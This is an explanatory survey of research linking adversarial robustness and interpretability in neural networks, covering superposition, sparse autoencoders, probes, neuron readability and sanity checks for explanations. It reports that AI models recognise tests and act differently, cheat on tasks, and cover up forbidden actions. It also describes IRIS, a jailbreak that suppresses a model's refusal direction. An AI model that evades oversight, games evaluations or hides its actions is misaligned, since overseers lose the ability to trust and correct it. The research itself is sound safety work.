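A more serious gap is that many real attacks aren't small changes in this sense. Someone can put a sticker on a road sign, or photograph it from an odd angle. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a sign on which somebody has altered the digit 3. Even shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can change thousands of colour values, though the picture looks the same to a person. The ring attack on KataGo used ordinary legal moves and no altered input.

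A proof also needs precise mathematical conditions on the inputs and outputs, such as "every picture within this distance gets the label *stop sign*". So image classifiers show that guarantees without understanding are possible, but only where someone can define both the attack and the failure exactly. Nobody can yet define either for the harms that most worry people about advanced AI, such as a model helping someone build a weapon or deceiving its developers.

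### Robust networks that are easier to read

Between 2018 and 2019, a group of researchers including Tsipras, Ilyas, Engstrom and Madry found that adversarial training had the unintended effect of making image classifiers easier to interpret in some ways. Tsipras and colleagues examined which pixels would most change a network's answer if altered. In an ordinary classifier, the pattern of these pixels looks like noise, but in an adversarially trained one it tends to follow the edges and shapes of the object. Engstrom and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks also have more units that correspond to concepts people recognise.

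Ilyas and colleagues explained this by proposing that pictures contain "non-robust features", faint patterns that really do predict the label but that a small change can reverse. An ordinary network uses these features because they help it classify pictures, but people don't notice them. To test this, the researchers altered each picture slightly so that a network misclassified it, then relabelled the picture with the network's wrong answer. To a person, the resulting training set looked mislabelled, with dogs marked "cat", for example. Yet a new network trained on it did well on unaltered, correctly labelled pictures. The alterations must therefore have contained real information about the classes.

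This also helps explain the loss of accuracy. Suppose a task has one obvious clue that is right 90% of the time and 100 faint clues that each point the right way by 0.3 on average, with independent random variation of standard deviation 1. The average of the faint clues has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every faint clue by 0.6 in the wrong direction makes that sign wrong 99.9% of the time. If the same shift is too small to flip the obvious clue, a robust classifier has to rely on that clue and is right only 90% of the time.

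Robust training caused the gain in readability in these experiments, since researchers trained similar networks with and without it. This helps the case for doing robustness research first, because some readability may come with it. But the networks are easier to read only in the sense that certain pictures of their workings make more sense to people, and nobody has reverse-engineered a large robust classifier as a result.

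There is also some evidence that making a network more interpretable can make it more robust. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) lists several techniques that were developed to make networks more interpretable and also made them harder to attack. One penalises a network when its output is too sensitive to small changes in the input. Low sensitivity to such changes is close to the definition of robustness, so this technique is weak evidence that understanding a network would protect it.

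### Superposition as a cause of weakness

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have proposed a different explanation, which starts inside the network. If features overlap, turning one on also turns others on slightly. When a network reads off feature j, it gets

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over the other features i,

where a is how active each feature is and v is its direction. The second term is interference. It is usually small, because few features are active at once, and the network can learn to ignore small signals. Suppose feature j overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others, and the network ignores anything below 0.2. One fully active neighbour adds only 0.1, which has no effect. But an attacker who nudges all 50 by 0.1 adds 0.5, and feature j appears to be present when it isn't.

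Elhage and colleagues first found this effect in 2022, in toy models whose vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment with networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and try to reconstruct them. They varied how often each feature appeared in the data, since rarer features lead to more superposition. Vulnerability rose with superposition, apart from a dip when features paired off in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and superposition.

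Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) made more exact predictions in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. For a simple network that represents its classes in fewer dimensions than there are classes, they derived the best possible attack from the overlaps between classes. A standard search found attacks that pointed in almost the same direction as the derived one, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When they gave every class its own dimension, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

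Their account also explains why an attack on one network often works on another. Networks trained on data with strong correlations had their features arranged in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred between them. With uncorrelated data, the arrangements differed and only 5% transferred.

These experiments establish causation in toy models, because the researchers changed the amount of superposition and vulnerability changed with it. Evidence from realistic networks is less direct. Gorton and Lewis could not alter superposition in ResNet18, a standard image classifier, so they compared versions with different amounts of adversarial training. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. Adversarial images also activated more features than clean images did, up to 2.8 times as many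 in the last layer. But adversarial training changes a network in many ways, some of which might make its activations easier to reconstruct without reducing superposition.

Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the layer just before the output in larger classifiers. With ten classes squeezed into two dimensions, overlaps between the classes predicted the side effects of attacks well (a correlation of 0.89). For example, an attack that made a classifier label a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. However, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that these classifiers' robustness stayed low and roughly flat as the width changed. Widening the layer changed the form of the attacks but did not stop them. Superposition in earlier layers might explain this, or the main cause might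 be something else. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

### Conflicting results on robust training

If superposition were the main cause, adversarial training should reduce it everywhere. Bereska and colleagues tested this prediction by estimating how many features a layer effectively uses. They train a sparse autoencoder, calculate each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation, and compute

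F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Four features with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of units gives their measure of superposition.

When networks had to separate only two classes, adversarial training increased the number of effective features, sometimes doubling it. With ten classes, it often reduced the number, by up to 60%. Larger networks were more likely to gain features. In ResNet-18, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the number in the deepest layers rose up to fourfold. So a network can become more robust while its superposition increases, at least by this measure. That counts against the simple version of the theory, although the measure depends on how well the autoencoder works, and one autoencoder may split what another treats as a single feature.

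Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to combine the theory with the earlier one about non-robust features. In a toy model with 100 features, Elimadi made 30 strong and 70 faint, and treated the faint ones as non-robust. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70, whereas ordinary training kept all 100 at two of the four settings. This suggests that robust training reduces overlap by discarding fragile features, which leaves fewer to store. But the set-up almost guarantees the result. The attacker's budget, a tenth of the average input's size, works out at roughly 1 or more, while a faint feature could never exceed 0.2. The attacker could easily swamp any faint feature, so keeping them would have done little to help the network.

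*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* concludes that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that nobody knows how common or necessary this mechanism is in ordinary deep networks. That seems right, and it means developers can't yet use the theory to build a robust classifier. If superposition turns out to be the main explanation, reducing it would serve both research programmes. But it would also limit what a network of a given size can do, since Gorton and Lewis point out that superposition lets a network do the work of a much larger one. The results from Bereska and colleagues suggest that a larger network might avoid some of that loss.

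### Whether this applies to language models

None of these experiments shows that adversarial training makes a large language model easier to read, or that superposition causes jailbreaks. In 2024, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* listed as an open question whether the results transfer to language models. Bereska and colleagues have since measured effective features in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, but did not train it adversarially or attack it.

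The conditions for superposition are present. Stevinson and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 tokens, or pieces of text, using a list of 4,096 numbers. But many jailbreaks are unlike adversarial pictures. A user might invent a story in which the forbidden answer seems appropriate, and the model could give that answer even if none of its features overlapped. The theory looks more plausible for jailbreaks that consist of apparently meaningless characters, which attackers find by following gradients, much as they find adversarial pictures.

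The evidence is better that knowledge of a language model's internals can help people attack it. Talluri describes a method called IRIS, which searches for text that suppresses the direction in a model's activations associated with refusing a request. It succeeded 90% of the time against GPT-3.5-Turbo and 76% of the time against GPT-4o. So a finding from interpretability can expose a weakness in robustness, but this result doesn't test whether overlapping features caused the weakness. A direct test would be to restrict superposition in a model and check whether attacks become harder. Bereska and colleagues propose doing this with softmax linear units, a change to the network's design meant to make individual units easier to interpret.

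## Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind and the change in interpretability programmes

Adversarial training made image classifiers somewhat easier to interpret. A team at Google DeepMind expected interpretability to improve robustness in language models. They predicted that a detector of harmful requests would cope better with requests unlike those in its training data if it relied on a few concepts that people could understand. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that this prediction had failed. The team cut back its main line of research, and by the end of 2026 the interpretability teams at both DeepMind and Anthropic had changed their goals.

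### Training a sparse autoencoder

The readable concepts were supposed to be the features that sparse autoencoders find in a model's activations. The team studied Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google. Between one layer and the next, the model holds a list of 3,584 numbers, x, for each token, and the autoencoder is trained on these lists.

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record x for every token.
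2. Compute f = σ(Wx + b), the strength of each feature. The list f is much longer than x (about 131,000 entries in some of DeepMind's autoencoders), and σ sets every entry below a threshold to zero.
3. Compute a reconstruction, x̂ = Vf + c. Each feature has a fixed direction, and this step adds up the directions in proportion to the features' strengths.
4. Adjust the autoencoder's weights to reduce the loss,

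‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features).

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Suppose one reconstruction uses 10 features and has an error of 4, while another uses 50 and has an error of 1. With λ = 0.05, the losses are 4.5 and 3.5, so training favours the 50-feature reconstruction. With λ = 0.1, they are 5 and 6, so training favours the 10-feature one.

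The autoencoder is trained without a predefined list of concepts. People, or another language model, name each feature afterwards by reading the texts that activate it.

A linear probe is much simpler than a sparse autoencoder. It computes a single score, w · x + b, from the model's activations x, and learns w from labelled examples of the thing to be detected, such as harmful and harmless requests. An autoencoder feature is also a weighted sum of the activations, with a cut-off. The main difference is that the autoencoder learns its weights by trying to reconstruct all the activations, without labels for anything in particular.

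A good reconstruction doesn't show that the autoencoder has found the concepts the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, reports a test on artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

The penalty depends only on the average number of active features, so ten features that are each active on 5% of tokens receive the same penalty as one that is active on 41% and nine that are each active on 1%. Smith and colleagues found that features that were active very frequently often made no sense to a reader. They removed most of these by also penalising the square of each feature's frequency, which made reconstruction only slightly worse.

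### The harmful-intent test

The detectors in DeepMind's test were meant to identify when a user wanted help doing harm, whether or not the model would have refused. The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, both public collections. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks to some of the harmful prompts and put some prompts inside harmless instructions, such as a request to count the words in them.

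The training set had 4,046 examples, and 1,014 more of the same kind were used to check the result. Another 3,850 examples from different collections tested the detectors on unfamiliar inputs. They included two new jailbreaks and two new harmless instructions, one to repeat the prompt in capitals and the other to list synonyms for its key words.

The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A detector using only the best single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data. A detector using about 20 features did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed about half the gap.

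The autoencoders lost information, which was part of the problem. When the team trained a linear probe on the reconstruction x̂ instead of x, the probe's score fell by 0.0018 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. A developer who checked only familiar prompts would hardly have noticed the loss.

The autoencoders did help the team to clean its data. One feature separated the two collections very well because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed differences like this before the final comparison, so the linear probe could not learn them either. The comparison therefore slightly understates how useful the autoencoders were. However, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) used simpler methods to find similar faults in other datasets.

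Smith and colleagues leave open two explanations for the failure. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would not isolate it. Alternatively, the autoencoders may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some, which better training might fix.

The probe's near-perfect score also left almost no room for improvement, so the test doesn't show which method would do better where probes struggle. The unfamiliar prompts included jailbreaks, but nobody had written them to fool the probe. An attacker who knew about the probe could search for prompts that evade it.

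### Why the team cut back

Smith and colleagues call their result disheartening but say it would not have changed their plans by itself. Other groups had reported at about the same time that autoencoders performed poorly at removing knowledge from models and at steering their behaviour. Kantamneni and Engels tested autoencoders in conditions that make concepts hard to detect, where they expected autoencoders to have an advantage. The autoencoders outperformed simpler methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods did not consistently improve results.

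The DeepMind team reasoned that if autoencoders were a big step forward, tasks where they outperform other methods should have been easier to find. It suspected that the field had invested too much in them, and turned to other projects, such as comparing versions of a model and studying models that researchers had trained to deceive. It still expected autoencoders to be useful for exploring failures that nobody understands.

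That exception matters for safety because training a probe requires labelled examples of its target, and someone auditing a model for an unknown objective has none. In the audits of models with hidden behaviours, auditors sometimes found a clue in autoencoder features that they had missed in ordinary conversation with the model.

The result is also weak support for the robustness-first argument, because probes, which performed better, read a model's activations as sparse autoencoders do. It is evidence for using a simple white-box tool over a complicated one, and developers have since put probes into the safeguards of deployed models.

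### The argument from complexity

Two months later, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott cited DeepMind's result in their AI Frontiers essay as part of a broader case against mechanistic interpretability. They regard large networks as complex systems, in which many parts interact and the whole has properties that no single part has. Weather is also such a system, and meteorologists forecast it without tracking every molecule. Drivers often can't explain why they chose one parking space over the one next to it, and Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to assume that a model's decisions will be easier to explain.

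They also doubt that a short explanation could cover terabytes of weights, because if a paragraph could capture what a model does, developers could probably build a far smaller model that does the same. Much of a model's size is needed to handle edge cases that no simple rule covers, so a short explanation would leave them out.

They add that the practical record is poor. For example, DeepMind researchers spent months studying Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and found a group of neurons that seemed to be involved in one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those neurons accounted for less of the model's performance.

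The argument is persuasive if the goal is one short explanation of a whole model. It is weaker against explanations that people consult one part at a time, as engineers do with aircraft manuals. An auditor may also have a narrow question that could have a short answer, such as whether a model recognised a test. But auditors have to know what to ask, and the dangerous edge cases may be ones that nobody has thought of.

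DeepMind's test partly supports the point about edge cases. A summary in 20 readable features worked on familiar prompts but lost accuracy on unfamiliar ones. However, a linear probe kept working on unfamiliar prompts, even though it reduces 3,584 numbers to one score. Whether compression loses unusual cases therefore depends on what it keeps, and the probe had learned what to keep from labelled examples.

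This fits Hendrycks and Hiscott's preference for representation engineering, which works with patterns across many neurons. They report that this approach has made models more honest and more resistant to adversarial attack, and has removed some dangerous knowledge. They also note that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that overall organisation matters more than any one component.

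Hendrycks and Hiscott would plan on the assumption that mechanistic interpretability will fail, but they don't ask researchers to stop it entirely, and they still want people to study models' internals.

### Pragmatic interpretability

The usual reply to the argument from complexity is that partial understanding can still be useful. Nanda, who runs the DeepMind team, once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time should help people "muddle through", as long as other methods fill the gaps.

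Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, turned this view into a research programme. Its main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed the model's recognition of tests, its rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The most effective pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did no better. The researchers' understanding of the model's internals was very incomplete, but it was enough to cast doubt on the original score. DeepMind acknowledges that side effects of the intervention are hard to rule out.

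Under the new approach, researchers start with a goal that would help people prepare for very advanced AI, such as stopping models from acting differently when tested. They then choose a task on current models that measures progress towards it. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only if these fail. The team still allows curiosity-driven research, but aims to limit the first stage to about two weeks and then look for a task that can confirm any insight.

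The team gives several reasons for the change:

- Models had begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising tests and cheating on tasks.
- Most existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and use tools.
- Progress towards complete reverse-engineering had been disappointing. Autoencoders still made substantial errors, and when researchers switched off one part of a network, other parts often compensated, which made it hard to tell what the first part had been doing.

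DeepMind also criticises its own earlier work. It spent much of 2024 on autoencoders, and for a time measured progress by how well they reconstructed activations with a given number of features. Nobody knew how good the reconstruction had to be, so the team learned little until it tried applying autoencoders to a task.

This policy makes sense for people who expect very advanced AI soon. DeepMind wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives special weight to the possibility that such AI arrives in two to five years. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that the uses of the most important breakthroughs are nearly impossible to predict. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would change, and might have done worse if they had considered only plans that would work within a decade. DeepMind wants ambitious reverse-engineering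 to continue and calls it one bet among several, but thinks an additional researcher will usually achieve more by working on a practical task.

### Whether single neurons are readable

The case for ambitious work received some support in October 2026. Researchers had turned to autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata, argues that this was mostly a mistake. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find some of the early evidence for superposition.

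In a preliminary audit of the open language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. By contrast, an automated study that Cammarata began at OpenAI, published in 2023, rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

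Cammarata thinks many neurons seem to detect a jumble of things because they came to detect them in small steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the final list of examples might think they had nothing in common.

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how heavily the audit weights weak activity, and Cammarata warns against treating it as precise. If the broader claim is right, it would also cast doubt on the theory that superposition makes ordinary networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. The toy-model experiments would still be valid, but realistic networks might have less of the overlap that the theory requires.

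Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), provides more systematic evidence from another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, or experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, another model could tell text that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, because someone who knows that a neuron responds to Colorado can rule out most random passages without knowing whether it also responds to Utah. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

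Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a compatible but narrower conclusion in November, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds the word "John", since the program is called John the Ripper.

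Shone and Dunlap read what neurons add using the J-lens, a tool for identifying the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a better version that discards some of the noisy data behind the original, so the readings may change as the tool improves.

A model can be hard to read even if its individual neurons are readable, because so many are active at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the rise in prediction error to 2.9% or less. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one second per neuron, a person would need 79 hours to read the neurons for a single token in the largest model. AI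 agents could read much faster, and a question about one behaviour might involve far fewer neurons. But the trend supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's doubt that people could grasp a complete account of a large model.

The practical results resemble DeepMind's. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. But neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to study unlearning, which is training meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Questioning the model alone might have suggested that the unlearning had worked, so in this case examining its neurons provided evidence about whether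 a defence was robust.

### Anthropic's new priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team described a change much like DeepMind's. The team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has focused more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It has also begun to study models at other levels of abstraction.

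Lindsey's reasons concern demand for the work. The first is that people may become less able to catch problems by reading a model's answers and written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what led to these actions, and studying a model's internals may help them find out.

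One of the team's newer tools shows how its methods have changed. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. The tool is still an autoencoder, but it produces text instead of a list of features. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, it revealed cases where the model had recognised a test without saying so. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true explanations, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

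These changes support a different kind of interpretability rather than putting robustness first. Both teams still work on models' internals, and Lindsey's worry about written reasoning is a reason to do more of this work, because it suggests that black-box monitoring will get worse as models improve. The changes do give some support to the first premise of the robustness-first argument, that large networks will stay opaque for the period that matters. DeepMind says that near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach, and Anthropic has moved effort towards nearer-term goals with little time left before 2027, the year by which Amodei wanted interpretability to detect most problems reliably. But someone can accept that premise and still prefer probes and other partial tools to more work on robustness.

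### The 2025 expert survey

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence of what a wider group of researchers would fund. Between December 2024 and March 2025, the survey team invited 515 researchers, most of them chosen because they had written important papers in the field, to rate areas of AI reliability and security. Only 53 replied, from universities, companies and civil society.

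The survey divided the field into 105 areas, and respondents rated the importance and tractability of the ones they knew from 1 to 5. The importance rating measured how much they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability rating measured how much they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25.

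| Area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Evaluations of deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
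| Evaluations of cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Neither robustness nor interpretability is among these five areas. Three of the five are evaluations, and the top one is predicting which abilities will emerge as models grow. Work on understanding models deeply, including mechanistic reasoning and finding information a model has learned but doesn't output, is in a separate group of eight areas that respondents considered very important but not tractable with $10 million and two years. The rest of that group is security engineering, such as controlling access to models and protecting their supply chains, which is different from making a model's behaviour robust.

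The exact order means little, because each area received only about five assessments on average. If one of the three people who rated the second-ranked area's tractability had scored it one point lower, the area's overall score would have fallen from 20.22 to 18.67, below fifth place. People also rated mainly their own specialities, so the survey compares different groups' opinions of their own work.

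The definition of tractability counts against any research that needs more time or money. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that understanding deep models probably requires larger programmes lasting several years, which is closer to Amodei's proposal than to Hendrycks and Hiscott's. The survey closed in the month DeepMind published its results on sparse autoencoders, so respondents judged the field before most of the changes that followed.

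## When explanations of a network are wrong

Smith and colleagues could tell that their autoencoders were losing information because they had labelled prompts to check against. An auditor looking for an unknown fault has no such labels, and a wrong explanation can look as convincing as a right one. Some researchers therefore think interpretability tools must themselves be robust before anyone relies on them for safety.

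Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, make this argument about methods such as LIME and heat maps. Nobody knows the true reasons for a network's output, so people have to judge explanations indirectly. Agreement between several methods is a good sign, but they may all be wrong. Schuster and Boge therefore first require each method to give consistent explanations of relevantly similar cases, and conclude that trustworthy deep learning depends on this. They accept that a consistent method can still be untrustworthy. For example, a method that gave the same explanation for every input would be consistent but useless. Their argument also assumes that trust requires explanations, which Shen denies.

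### Saliency maps and scrambled networks

Saliency maps are heat maps like the ones for chest X-rays. The simplest kind uses the gradient. If S(x) is the network's score for a label such as "bird", and x is the picture, the map is

E(x) = ∂S/∂x.

The gradient measures how fast the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Other methods adjust the calculation to get a cleaner picture. Guided backpropagation, for example, sets negative values to zero as it works backwards through the network.

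Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested saliency methods by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputing the map each time. A map that explains what the network learned should change. Plain gradient maps did, but guided backpropagation gave almost the same map even when every weight was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a network.

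Two other methods were harder to judge because both multiply the gradient by the picture, which leaves the picture visible in the map. After the researchers had scrambled several layers, a person could still make out the bird, although the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for the label and which counted against it.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. If a saliency map of a CT scan looks the same whether the network was trained on real or random diagnoses, the map can't be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses. For a network trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

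*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of sanity checks depend on the task. When a picture contains only one object, a map that outlines it can look right for almost any network. The study used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its maps for trained and random networks clearly differed. A failed test is therefore good evidence against using a method on that task, but weaker evidence against the method in general.

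Attackers can also corrupt explanations. Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, describe earlier work in which tiny changes to an input made explanations highlight arbitrary features. Small changes to a model's weights can corrupt its explanations for many inputs without reducing its accuracy, and researchers have shown that this can disguise a biased model. For gradient-based explanations, Wicker and colleagues pass ranges of values forwards and backwards through the network to calculate a range containing every explanation an attacker could produce with changes of a given size. Training with this range as a constraint gave certified explanations on six datasets, from financial records to medical images. In a small demonstration, however, the strictest setting turned the network into a linear classifier, so the explanations may be stable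 partly because the model is simpler.

It isn't always clear what a correct explanation would be. *Position*, a paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, attributes many failures to methods that don't address a well-defined problem. For instance, popular methods assign importance to inputs unrelated to what the model predicts. Suppose a thermometer's reading is a patient's temperature plus an error caused by the room, and a second sensor measures only that error. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first. An explanation that gives the second sensor a high weight describes the model correctly, but a doctor might conclude from it that the room's temperature is a sign of illness.

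### A neuron whose meaning changed with the dataset

A common way to label a neuron is to read the sentences that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) tried this on BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described an event, such as talks about a new football stadium. In novels, they described characters pulling things like documents or a business card out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Someone who used only one of these collections could have confidently given the neuron a misleading label.

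Two annotators looked for patterns in groups of ten sentences, without knowing which groups were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the groups that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of the random groups. But they also found one in 82% of the groups that most activated a random direction, an arbitrary mixture of neurons. A clear pattern is therefore poor evidence that a neuron has a special role. Across four collections of text, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

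Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences, with similar ones close together and each collection in its own region. The top sentences for any direction come from one edge of a region, so they are often neighbours and therefore alike. Some patterns did hold more widely. Within a single collection, for about a quarter of the word–neuron pairs they examined, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. About 6% of the pairs had the same trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

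The study recommends testing every label on several datasets. The neurons it examined were the 768 numbers in BERT's final summary of a sentence, so its results may not apply to other units in a network. Still, Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main job would be more convincing if it held up on several kinds of text and the same claim about random directions held up clearly less well.

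### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number. At the usual 5% threshold, 10,000 comparisons on pure noise would give about 500 false findings.

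*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from AI. Researchers have obtained plausible explanations of networks with random weights from saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and methods that search for circuits, meaning small groups of parts that together produce a behaviour. The paper proposes running the same analysis on many scrambled copies of the network. If the explanation of the trained network has a score T, such as a probe's accuracy, then

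p = (1 + number of scrambled copies that score at least T) / (B + 1),

where B is the number of copies. If the trained network is really no different from the scrambled ones, p will be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. Twenty copies are just enough for a result below 0.05, because the smallest possible p is then 1/21, or 0.048.

The paper applies this test to three kinds of probe, with 100 scrambled copies each.

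| What the probe reads | Model | Against guessing | Against scrambled copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Better at every layer | Not significantly better at any layer |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Better at every layer | Better only in the middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia-160M | Better at every layer | Better by the final layers |

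Probes do well on scrambled networks because the networks still pass on information about their input words. If a review contains "superb", a trace of that word remains even after random processing. In the geography test, the scrambled copies kept the trained model's initial representation of each word. From those representations alone, a probe could account for about 45% of the variation in location, and it could still account for about 38% after they had passed through random layers.

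How much this matters for safety depends on what the probe is for. DeepMind's probe for harmful requests can be a useful filter whether or not the model computes anything about harm. But a probe that separates test prompts from real ones is weak evidence that the model recognises tests, because the two sets of prompts may contain different words. Comparing the model with scrambled networks would help show whether it had computed anything beyond that difference in wording.

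### Causal tests

The standard response to these problems is an intervention, in which researchers change something inside the network and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. This is better evidence than a correlation, but several explanations can pass the same test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. An input X is 0 or 1, two internal units A and B each copy it, and the output Y is 1 if either unit is 1.

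Suppose one analyst holds B at 0, sees that Y still equals X, and concludes that A is the mechanism. Another holds A at 0, sees the same result, and concludes that B is the mechanism. The two explanations are equally simple, so preferring the simpler one doesn't help. A better test is to set A to 1 while X is 0. Y becomes 1, but it would stay at 0 if B alone were the mechanism. The same test on B rules out A alone, so only an explanation that includes both units fits the results.

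Here the analysts knew which units to change. A large network has many backup routes, some of which may work only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal them. An intervention can also activate a route that the network would not normally use. The paper cites work in which sufficiently flexible causal methods found explanations even for random networks, so causal tests need a random comparison too. For example, if a model behaves worse when researchers suppress its recognition that it is being tested, they can also suppress random patterns of the same strength. If its behaviour gets just as bad, the first result is only weak evidence that suppressing test recognition in particular caused the change.

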